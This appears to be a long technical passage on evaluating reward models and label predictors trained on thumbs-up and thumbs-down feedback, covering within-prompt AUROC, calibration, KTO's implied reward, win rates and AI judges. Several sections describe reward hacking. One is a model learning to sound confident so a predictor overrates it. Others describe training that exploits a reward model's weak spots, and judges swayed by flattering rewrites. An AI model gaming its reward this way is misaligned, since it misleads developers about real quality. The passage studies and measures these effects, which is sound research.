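In the earlier four-answer example, users approve the two answers to the easy prompt 88% and 73% of the time, and the two answers to the hard prompt 27% and 12% of the time. The table compares four predictors, assuming that each answer gets the same number of labels. A predictor that uses only the prompt predicts 81% for both answers to the easy prompt and 19% for both answers to the hard one. A predictor that distinguishes only the better answer from the worse predicts 57% for the better answer and 43% for the worse on both prompts. The last column calculates AUROC only from pairs of answers to the same prompt.

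| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | AUROC | AUROC within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt only | 81% | 0.49 | 0.156 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Better or worse only | 57% | 0.68 | 0.244 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| True chance of each answer | 81% | 0.47 | 0.151 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

All four predictors are perfectly calibrated. The prompt-only predictor has an AUROC of 0.81 because 81% of the thumbs up come from the easy prompt and 81% of the thumbs down from the hard one. When a thumbs-up answer is paired with a thumbs-down answer, the thumbs-up answer therefore scores higher in 65% of pairs and ties in another 31%, and AUROC counts each tie as half. But this predictor could only choose at random between two answers to the same prompt, whereas the predictor with an AUROC of 0.57 would choose the better answer every time.

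Even perfect knowledge of the four chances raises the AUROC only from 0.81 to 0.84 and does not raise the accuracy. This is because, based on the Brier scores, differences between prompts account for 37% of the variance in the labels, differences between answers to the same prompt account for 2%, and the remaining 60% is chance.

The prompt-only predictor would also be useless as a reward in many forms of reinforcement learning. These methods generate a group of answers to a prompt and subtract the group's average score from each answer's score, so only differences within the group influence training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this type that discards any group whose scores are all equal. Because the prompt-only predictor gives every answer to a prompt the same score, the method would discard every group and the language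 model would learn nothing.

### Ranking answers to the same prompt

The ordinary AUROC misses this fault because of the pairs it contains. When each record has its own prompt, every pair of a good and a bad answer spans two prompts. The remedy is to collect labels on several answers to each of a smaller set of prompts, and to count only pairs that share a prompt. If $G_x$ and $B_x$ are the good and bad answers to prompt $x$, then

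$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_{i\in G_x}\sum_{j\in B_x}\big(\mathbb{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\mathbb{1}[p_i=p_j]\big)}{\sum_x |G_x|\,|B_x|}$$

This turns the labels into comparisons. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy on preference pairs in the same way, with ties counting as half. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the measure, so a predictor that uses only the prompt always gets 0.5. The highest possible value in the example is 0.73, because users sometimes approve the worse answer and reject the better one.

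Prompts whose answers all have the same label contribute nothing to this test. In the example, the labels of two answers to a prompt disagree 32% of the time, so 300 prompts with two labelled answers each would supply about 97 usable pairs, and a measured value of 0.73 would have a margin of error of about 0.09. Labelling four answers per prompt doubles the number of labels but gives six pairs per prompt instead of one, although pairs that share an answer are not independent. Hearts are too rare for this test because, at a rate of 0.1%, two answers to a prompt would disagree about once in 500 prompts. The developer therefore has to ask users or paid raters for labels. One person should label all the answers to a given prompt, so that the same threshold applies to each.

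Rescaling the scores can serve a similar purpose. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Part of it consists of prompts with 32 answers each, and a program has marked each answer right or wrong. Before calculating AUROC, the researchers rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, which removes any difference in level between prompts.

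The gap between the two kinds of ranking can be large. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the results with reference scores. The correlation across all answers was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 once each prompt's average was subtracted. Choosing the top-scored answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved. It found the best answer 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct values, so two-thirds of the pairs that Landesberg examined for ties had equal scores.

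Good ranking within prompts is still not enough for decisions that pool prompts, such as selecting training data. *Poolwise* tests this by training reward models on prompts with four rated answers each. Let $e_j$ be the score of answer $j$ minus its rating, and let $\bar e$ be the average of these errors for the prompt. The squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + \bar e^{\,2}$$

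The sum on the right concerns differences between answers, while $\bar e^{\,2}$ concerns the prompt's average. One version of the training kept both terms, and another dropped $\bar e^{\,2}$. With 1.7-billion-parameter models, the version without $\bar e^{\,2}$ ranked 76.1% of pairs within a prompt correctly, compared with 75.3% for the full version. But when each model selected the top 30% of a mixed pool of answers, the full version's selection had an average human rating 0.12 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. A third version, trained with the prompts' average ratings shuffled, also selected worse answers than the full version. The ordinary AUROC is therefore still useful for evaluating pooled selection, though it is little use for judging choices within a prompt.

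### Correcting for oversampled positives

When positive labels are rare, developers often raise their share of the training data, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. A common way is to keep every positive example and discard most of the others at random. Going from 0.1% to 10% raises the odds of a positive label from 0.001/0.999 to 0.1/0.9, which is a factor of 111. The predictor learns the odds in the altered data, so its scores are too high for ordinary use. If $p'$ is the predictor's score, the corrected chance is

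$$p = \frac{p'}{p' + 111\,(1-p')}$$

| Score after oversampled training | Chance in use |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts $\log 111$, or about 4.7, from every score. This preserves their order, so neither kind of AUROC changes, but it changes the forecasts greatly. Without the correction, a predictor that had learned only the overall rate would forecast hearts on 10% of answers, 100 times the true rate. Giving each positive example 111 times the weight in the log loss has the same effect as oversampling and requires the same correction.

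The formula assumes that the developer discarded examples at random. If they discarded a larger share from casual conversations than from factual ones, the two kinds need different factors. The formula also restores the rate of hearts at the time of collection, which may have changed since. To check the result, the developer can compare the corrected predictions with the frequencies of hearts in recent records that keep the natural rate.

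Correcting the scores is less helpful when they are used as rewards. Two answers scored 0.5 and 0.1 differ by 0.4 before the correction and by only 0.008 after it. If the developer adds the scores to other rewards, the corrected scores will hardly influence training unless the developer raises their weight.

### Why implied reward is not a probability

A developer who trains with KTO has no separate label predictor and might read the implied reward as one. In the earlier example, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and implied rewards of 8 and −4, Hugging Face's training log would show a margin of 1.2 between the good and the bad answer. The logistic function of 1.2 is 0.77, which under DPO would be the predicted probability that the good answer beats the bad one. With binary labels, the two answers usually belong to different prompts and aren't compared with each other, so 0.77 doesn't have that meaning.

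The average margin also doesn't show how the gains are spread across answers. An average of 1.2 could mean that every good answer scores 1.2 above the bad ones, or that one in ten scores 12 above them and the rest score the same as the bad ones. In the second case, the model has learned to separate only a tenth of the good answers from the bad.

KTO's loss doesn't aim at probabilities in the first place. Suppose that users approve an answer with chance $q$, that both weights are 1, and that the reference point stays fixed. Write $v$ for $\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$, which is the answer's value when its label is good. When its label is bad, the value is $1-v$. The expected loss is

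$$q(1-v) + (1-q)v = q + (1-2q)\,v$$

This is a straight line in $v$, so the loss is lowest at $v = 1$ if $q$ is above one half and at $v = 0$ if $q$ is below. KTO therefore pushes $v$ towards 1 whether 60% or 99% of users approve of the answer. With log loss, the best value for the 60% answer would be 0.6.

Binary Classifier Optimization uses log loss, but its implied reward still cannot match approval on every prompt, because no model can raise or lower that reward for all the answers to a prompt at once. Suppose users would approve any answer to one prompt 90% of the time and any answer to another prompt 10% of the time. A calibrated score would be the same for all answers to a given prompt, but higher for the first prompt than for the second. But if all the answers to a prompt have the same implied reward, that reward has to be 0, so both prompts would get the same score and no single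 shift could make it right for both.

Implied reward also tends to rank answers less accurately than a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same six language models, using the same comparisons and loss. The separate models were usually more accurate on new answers from the same source, and on answers the researchers had paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, implied reward did as well or better. The researchers attribute the difference to implied reward's stronger dependence on the exact words of an answer. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) also found that DPO's implied reward was less accurate, across three model sizes and four random seeds.

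A model's implied reward can rank answers accurately even if the model can't write good ones. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On networks outside the training data, the implied reward ranked the valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but the same model produced no valid routes when it had to write them. An answer whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion gains 6.9 in implied reward, but the model will still almost never write it.

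### Calibrating a score and calibrating a margin

A published calibration figure may describe comparisons even when the predictor learned from single answers. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on 186,000 answers from real conversations. A language model had sorted the users' reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. WildReward estimates the chance that the reaction exceeds each of the first three levels, and its score is

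$$R(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\text{level} > k \mid x,y)$$

The score runs from 1 to 4. With only two levels, it would be an ordinary label predictor's output plus 1.

WildReward has a reported calibration error of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an established reward model. The researchers took pairs of answers from RM-Bench and converted the difference $d$ between the two scores into a confidence of $\sigma(ad+b)$. They fitted $a$ and $b$ on half of the pairs, a procedure called Platt scaling, and measured the calibration error on the other half. The low error means that WildReward's margin is a good guide to how often it picks the better answer. When the researchers kept only the pairs with a margin above 0.2, about half of them, accuracy rose to 87%.

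A calibrated margin does not indicate whether either answer is acceptable. Scores of 3.6 and 3.1 give the same confidence as scores of 1.6 and 1.1, because both pairs differ by 0.5, but users might approve both answers in the first pair and neither in the second.

Peng and colleagues tested WildReward's absolute scores by AUROC on 948 held-out records with positive or negative reactions. It did much better than reward models trained on comparisons. This is evidence that WildReward ranks answers well across prompts, but not that its scores match the frequency of positive reactions. A developer could test that by fitting $\sigma(aR+b)$ to labels on single answers and comparing the predicted chances with the frequencies in new records. A predictor that used only the prompt could also have had a high AUROC on these records. The pairwise tests rule out that explanation, since the 8-billion-parameter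 version chose the better answer in 78% of RM-Bench's pairs of normal difficulty.

In HelpSteer2, *Poolwise* found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in six other reward models' scores, but almost none of the variance in human ratings. This makes fixed cut-offs unreliable. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the answers to half of the prompts in HelpSteer, an older dataset, kept 26% to 35% of the answers to the other half. The same cut-offs kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect a real difference in quality, because the answers in the two datasets come from different sources.

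A predictor can also do well overall but fail on one kind of prompt. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of their data, where users had objected to a justified refusal. With the correction, the 4-billion-parameter WildReward preferred the refusal in 90.4% of the pairs where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without it. Results on chat, mathematics and code differed by only about one point. However, the correction lowered accuracy from 97% to 72% on pairs where the helpful answer was right. A developer who calculated only an average might have missed both effects.

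### Calibration during training

A predictor that is calibrated on the old model's answers can become inaccurate as fine-tuning changes them. Suppose the old model has a good answer half the time, and it writes confidently when it does and hedges when it doesn't. Users approve 80% of the confident answers and 50% of the hedged ones. A predictor that detects only the tone gives scores of 0.8 and 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated on these answers, with an AUROC of 0.66.

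The developer then trains the model to raise these scores, and it learns to write every answer confidently. If users still approve only half of the answers that it would previously have hedged, the approval rate stays at 65%, but the predictor now forecasts 80%. Its AUROC also falls to 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. The developer could not detect either change using set-aside labels for the old model's answers.

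Lin and colleagues measured this kind of decay in an experiment from October 2026. They trained a language model to propose changes to the way other language models are built and trained. Testing a proposal properly meant training a model, so they used the improvement predicted by GPT-6-sol as the reward instead. GPT-6-sol's prompt contained the results of 100 real experiments. These records stayed fixed in one version of the study, while in the other the researchers paused at intervals to run the new proposals with the highest predictions and add the results.

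With fixed records, the predictor at first ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly, but by step 128 of training this had fallen to 37%, worse than guessing. Its average overestimate reached about 2.0 at step 96, in units scaled to each task. With recalibration, the overestimate was 0.85 at step 96 and 0.17 at step 128, after a further update, and the predictor still ranked 61% of pairs correctly. The new records improved ranking even on identical proposals. At step 96, the updated predictor ranked 61% of the recalibrated version's pairs correctly, compared with 46% using the original records.

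One proposal for the NanoChat model family shows how an error spreads. It changed the optimiser, the procedure that updates a model during training. The original predictor expected an improvement of between 0.7 and 1.25, but the real result was −1.46. With fixed records, the change's share of the training proposals for NanoChat grew from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other version, the first recalibration included the real result, and the share dropped to 8%.

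Testing the highest-rated proposals led to larger gains than testing random ones. After 96 steps, adding results for the highest-rated proposals led to an average real gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text on held-out tasks with standard language models, compared with 10.8 when the same number of new proposals were tested at random. Lin and colleagues suggest that random testing can miss the overestimated changes that training is about to reinforce.

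These predictions were about experiments, not user approval, and GPT-6-sol needed only new text in its prompt. A label predictor would need fresh labels on the current model's answers, then further training or a new Platt fit. Labelling the highest-scored answers would correct the errors that training is most likely to exploit. Because those answers are not representative, the developer would also need to label a random sample to estimate the predictor's overall calibration.

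### Whether predictor tests forecast the trained model

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), treats evaluating the quality of the feedback as separate from evaluating the ability of the trained model. How closely the two are related depends on how developers use the predictor and has to be measured.

Frick and colleagues ran an experiment with nine reward models. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and for each prompt the researchers paired the top-scored answer with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

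The best copy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, while the original Llama model scored 1178. A gap of 44 points means the stronger model wins about 56% of comparisons. The reward models' accuracy on human comparisons was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models were almost uncorrelated with the scores, and RewardBench results were negatively correlated. A reward model's performance on its weakest category of prompts tended to predict the scores better than its average performance. The researchers suggest that a language model can exploit any weakness in the reward model during training.

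With only nine reward models, an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, which makes the best one look somewhat better than it is. Their training method used only the order of scores within each prompt, so the experiment could not have shown a benefit from absolute calibration.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each select the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven benchmarks. The average results correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on RewardBench 2. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the same pattern on its own benchmark for code and mathematics. In these tests, the reward model only chooses between finished answers, which is much the same job as in the reward-model benchmarks, and the language model itself doesn't change.

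The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 different reward models. The language model initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced results close to the DPO version's. But results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model or had learned from different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. A low benchmark score suggested poor results, but differences among the higher scores predicted little.

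Peng and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that includes WildReward, a predictor trained on reactions to single answers. They trained a Llama model with DPO, using either WildReward or ArmoRM to choose the pairs. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM, although ArmoRM scores higher on RewardBench (90.4 against 86.0). WildReward was more accurate on the hard part of RM-Bench and had better-calibrated margins, but two reward models are too few to tell which of these mattered. Generating answers during training was also important, since WildReward raised the average only to 58.6 when the pairs were prepared in advance.

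Ranking accuracy may be a poor predictor partly because it counts every mistake as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that reward errors affect training differently and don't always harm it. For example, an error on an answer the language model never writes can't affect training on the model's own answers. Malik and colleagues also cite evidence that both the spread and the order of scores among a model's answers to one prompt affect training. None of these experiments tested whether calibration on user labels predicts the trained model's approval rate.

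### The language model's own confidence

In research on language models, "calibration" can also mean how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. The model may state its confidence as a percentage, or researchers may infer it from how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. A label predictor instead estimates the chance that a user will approve an answer. That estimate can differ from the language model's confidence, since a user may approve a confident mistake or reject an honest "I'm not sure".

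Training can distort this confidence. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a confident wrong guess gets the same reward as a hesitant one. In their tests, such training had a small effect. Averaged over four sets of questions, ECE rose from 0.173 to 0.186 for a Llama model and from 0.201 to 0.206 for a Mistral model, and it hardly changed for a Qwen model.

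One remedy has the model state a confidence $c$ with each answer and adds a Brier penalty to the reward. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $z - (c-z)^2$. For an answer with a chance $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$q - q(1-q) - (c-q)^2 = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals $q$, the true chance that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then $q^2$, so the model still gains by giving answers that are more likely to be correct.

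Yu and colleagues tested RLCR, a method that rewards agreement between stated confidence and correctness. For all three models, RLCR had a lower average ECE than correctness-only training, but also a lower average AUROC, which fell from 0.77 to 0.70 for Llama. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured confidence by the model's own statements for RLCR and by agreement between repeated answers for correctness-only training. They also found that a model trained with RLCR often stated different confidences for answers with the same meaning. Their own method, which doesn't ask for a stated confidence, rewards correct answers for agreeing with the model's other attempts and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. It reduced the average ECE to between 0.11 and 0.13.

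## Win rates, AI judges and benchmark scores as substitutes

To find out whether fine-tuning worked, a developer needs judgments of the new model's own answers. Before release, these usually come from win rates, AI judges and benchmarks. Many of these tests are built around comparisons, so they arguably don't apply to a model trained on binary labels.

### Whether comparison tests apply

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

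1. The training signal was absolute. A thumbs up records that an answer was good enough, without reference to another answer.
2. The test is relative. A judge records which of two answers is better.
3. Relative results do not determine absolute ones.
4. A comparison test therefore cannot show whether training produced more answers that are good enough.

Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings judge each response on its own. Most published experiments instead use preference comparisons split into separate positive and negative examples. A win rate suits that data because the labels came from comparisons.

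The premise about the test is true of win rates but not of every benchmark. A mathematics benchmark marks each answer right or wrong, and some AI judges score answers one at a time, so the argument doesn't apply to these tests.

The third premise follows because the threshold cancels when two answers are compared. Suppose the fine-tuned model beats the reference model 65% of the time on every prompt. In the threshold model, its answers then have log-odds of approval 0.62 higher. That increase would raise approval from 90% to 94%, or from 10% to 17%, and in the second case users would still reject most of the fine-tuned model's answers. A developer who knew only the win rate could not tell these cases apart. If the improvement varies between prompts, approval may not rise at all.

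Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show which test belongs to comparison data. They ask what single number could summarise a language model's quality if a developer had comparisons and made no further assumptions. They set two conditions. With one prompt, one answer and one opposing answer, the number must rise with the chance that the answer wins. It must also weight every prompt, answer and opposing answer by how often it occurs. They prove that only a form of win rate meets both conditions:

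$$\text{average over } x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta,\; y_0 \sim \pi_0 \text{ of } h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the opposing model and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. When $h(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate. The proof rules out accuracy on stored pairs as a test of a language model, because the model might rarely write the answers in those pairs.

Zhang and Ranganath don't consider binary labels, but their reasoning carries over. If one replaces the chance of winning with the chance of a thumbs up, there is no opponent left to average over:

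$$\text{average over } x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta \text{ of } h\big(P(\text{thumbs up} \mid x, y)\big)$$

With $h(p) = p$, this is the approval rate of the model's own answers. So the natural test is a win rate for comparison data and an approval rate for binary labels.

Anyone can compare two models' answers, however the developers trained the models. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines the win rate as the average probability that an answer from one model beats an answer from a chosen reference model. This definition doesn't mention training or require the Bradley-Terry model. The developer only needs to be able to estimate preferences between the kinds of answers that the two models write.

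Zhang and Ranganath also give a reason to doubt that a test has to match the training method. They prove that lowering the DPO loss doesn't necessarily raise the win rate, even though DPO learns from comparisons. Researchers still rightly test DPO models by win rate, because people prefer one answer or the other regardless of which loss produced it.

A win rate is a meaningful measurement of a model trained on binary labels, but that doesn't mean it measures approval. It is too strong to say that comparison tests don't apply to such a model, because they can help a developer who has to release one of two models and wants to know which one people prefer. But a developer who collected thumbs-down labels to reduce unacceptable answers needs to count those answers.

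Even as a measure of preference, a win rate depends on the opponent. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranks models by their win rates against a single fixed opponent, with a large Qwen model as the judge, and compares the results with a human ranking. The rank correlation was 0.51 when the opponent was QwQ 32B and 0.35 when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without ties, about 75% of pairs of models were in the human order with QwQ 32B as the opponent, and 68% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Opponents can matter partly because judges' preferences sometimes form cycles. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of samples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge did so in 7.6%.

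### KTO's results in 2024

The original tests of KTO show how these measurements can diverge. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on a mixture of three comparison datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the target answers for supervised fine-tuning, judging them on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. When the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

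Some of KTO's advantage may reflect length. Without supervised fine-tuning, DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO models' answers stayed about the same length. Even after supervised fine-tuning, a 30-billion-parameter DPO model that was supposed to recommend a television show also wrote the user's next questions and answered them. In a win rate, an answer like that counts as one loss, the same as one that was slightly less helpful than its rival.

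To check GPT-4's verdicts, the researchers also had annotators compare Mistral-7B models' answers with stored answers from OpenAssistant. They dropped questions that needed expertise, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each method. The table repeats the win rates given earlier, in per cent, with 90% margins of error.

| Judge | KTO | DPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 10.8 |
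| GPT-4 | 65.2 ± 3.6 | 60.0 ± 3.7 | 5.2 |

The gap is statistically significant with human judges but not with GPT-4. However, the two gaps differ by only 5.6 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points if the four measurements are independent. The data are compatible with the gap being the same for both judges, so they don't show that GPT-4 failed to detect a difference that people noticed.

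GPT-4 was a noisy substitute for the annotators. It agreed with individual human judgements 68.7% of the time for KTO and 65.9% for DPO. Two judges who chose independently, one at GPT-4's win rates and the other at the annotators', would agree about 57% and 52% of the time. Random disagreement pulls win rates towards 50% and shrinks the gap between KTO and DPO, which would explain GPT-4's smaller gap more simply than Theorem 4.2 does.

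Benchmark scores for another Mistral-based model show a larger problem. The researchers trained it on UltraFeedback with DPO, KTO and several altered versions of KTO. One version removed the logistic function $\sigma$, so that examples far from the reference point kept their full influence.

| Training | School mathematics | Reasoning | Questions in several languages | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
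| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO without $\sigma$ | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

Without $\sigma$, the reasoning score fell from 46.3 to 6.1, yet the model's win rate in the AI judge's comparisons was higher than DPO's. A developer who looked only at win rates would have preferred this model to the DPO one. Part of the fall may come from answers in the wrong format, since the reasoning test requires an exact match with the expected answer and the model's mathematics score rose slightly. The ordinary KTO model had the best win rate but lost 5 points on questions in several languages.

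These benchmarks are absolute tests, since each answer is right or wrong. They can detect damage that doesn't show up in a win rate, but they don't measure whether users would approve of the model's answers to their own prompts.

### Ratings against rankings

The difference between relative and absolute tests would matter less if people comparing two answers reached the same verdict as people rating each answer separately. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this with answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. One group of 13 annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 chose the better of two answers or called them equal. GPT-3.5 did both tasks on a larger set. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings, so an answer rated 5 counted as preferred to one rated 4.

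The two methods disagreed on 59% of pairs for humans and 58% for GPT-3.5. The detailed figures show how much of this disagreement comes from ties.

| Result for a pair of answers | Humans, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer preferred | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Tie in the rankings only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
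| Opposite answers preferred | 14.2% | 8.9% |

For humans, about 45 of the 59 percentage points of disagreement between ratings and rankings involve a tie under one method, and only 14 are reversals. Someone can give two answers a 5 and still prefer one, so a tied rating followed by a choice is not a contradiction. But when both methods picked a winner, they picked different ones in 34% of pairs for humans and 38% for GPT-3.5.

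The study also does not isolate the effect of using ratings rather than rankings, because different people did each task, and people who do the same task also disagree. Agreement between one annotator's ranking and the majority of three others was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to make each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed, so some of its ties reflect sensitivity to order.

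The 59% figure also can't be applied to thumbs up or down, because two levels would produce more ties than a scale from 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers were rated above 4. If those counted as a thumbs up and the rest as a thumbs down, 68% of pairs would tie even if the two labels in each pair were independent, compared with 41% in the human ratings.

#### When the test matches the training

Bansal and colleagues also asked whether each method favours models trained on its own kind of data. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model selected the best. Human judges compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

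When the judges ranked answers, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, those chosen by a reward model trained on ratings won 39.2%, and those chosen by one trained on rankings won 45.1%. When the judges rated answers, the ratings model gained 5 points over ordinary answers and the rankings model gained 4.3. Each reward model did better than the other when the judges gave the kind of feedback it was trained on, which Bansal and colleagues call evaluation inconsistency.

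The ranking test favoured the rankings model by 5.9 points, about as large as the margin of error with 553 prompts. The rating test favoured the ratings model by only 0.7 points, which is no detectable preference. The rating test was also partly relative, because the researchers counted a win when Alpaca's answer had a higher rating than DaVinci's and half a win when the ratings were equal. Frequent ties would therefore have made the differences smaller. The researchers did not use the ratings to count how many answers were good enough.

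In the main experiment, the researchers selected from finished answers instead of fine-tuning the model, but they report the same pattern when they fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers. They also found it when they converted the ratings into rankings before training, which suggests that the loss function was not the whole cause. For a developer with binary labels, the risk is that a ranking test understates how much a model trained on absolute feedback has improved compared with one trained on rankings.

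### AI judges that compare and AI judges that score

An AI judge can compare two answers or score one at a time. Tripathi and colleagues tested how easily style affects each kind of judgment. They began with pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, and recorded which answer a judge preferred. Another model, instructed to leave the facts unchanged, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering. The rewritten answer beat the other in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two directly, but in only 9% when the judge scored each from 1 to 7.

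A second experiment used pairs of answers that both followed all the formatting instructions, so they were equally good on the stated criterion. Four judges gave the two answers equal scores 85% to 93% of the time. When the judges compared the answers directly, the prompt allowed ties, but they declared one only 2% to 7% of the time and otherwise chose based on small differences in style.

A judge that gave every answer the same score would also resist distraction, so the researchers checked whether bad answers received lower scores. They made some answers break one, two or three formatting instructions, then rewrote those faulty answers to sound assertive. The correct answer still scored higher than the faulty one about as often as before the rewrite. Direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the faulty answer broke only one or two instructions.

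The judges were open models from 2024 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for current models. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that absolute scores also have weaknesses. Raters may use the same scale differently, and a score can miss a small difference that a comparison would reveal. But that insensitivity is often an advantage when the aim is to find out whether answers meet a requirement.

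### The dispute over user feedback

The choice of test affects conclusions about the value of user feedback. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that written feedback in chat logs was a noisy training signal. They found prompts where a user had criticised the answer, had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer, and trained smaller models to imitate it. GPT-4o-mini received the original answer and the user's criticism in one version, and only the prompt in another.

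The table shows the results of training on WildChat conversations. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers on MT-Bench and on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna 7B | MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | WildBench, Vicuna 7B | WildBench, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
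| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised prompts, criticism hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers to criticised prompts, criticism used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Both MT-Bench scores rose when the criticism was used, but both WildBench scores fell. With data from LMSYS, the criticism improved only Vicuna's MT-Bench score and again lowered both WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

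The KTO row is the closest to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the only feedback KTO used was whether each reaction was positive or negative. KTO improved Mistral but did little or nothing for Vicuna. The comparison with the other rows is uneven because those models were trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers, while the KTO models were trained only on the original chatbots' answers.

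The labels were also unreliable, partly because GPT-4o-mini had to detect the feedback in users' messages. In conversations that the researchers had annotated in full, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the messages with feedback. Feedback collected with a thumbs button would not have this detection noise.

#### The reply

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that user feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to detect the improvement. They had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. A stronger Gemini model, given the feedback, then graded whether each revision had fixed the problem. The same model also acted as a judge, comparing the two revisions without the feedback and choosing the better one.

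For the first tests, the researchers took good answers to 500 prompts and made four faulty versions of each, for example by reversing a condition or omitting a crucial detail. Feedback that explained the correction raised the share of fixed answers from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 49% to 81% for Qwen. The word "wrong" alone, the nearest equivalent to a thumbs down, raised it by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. On 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the share rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

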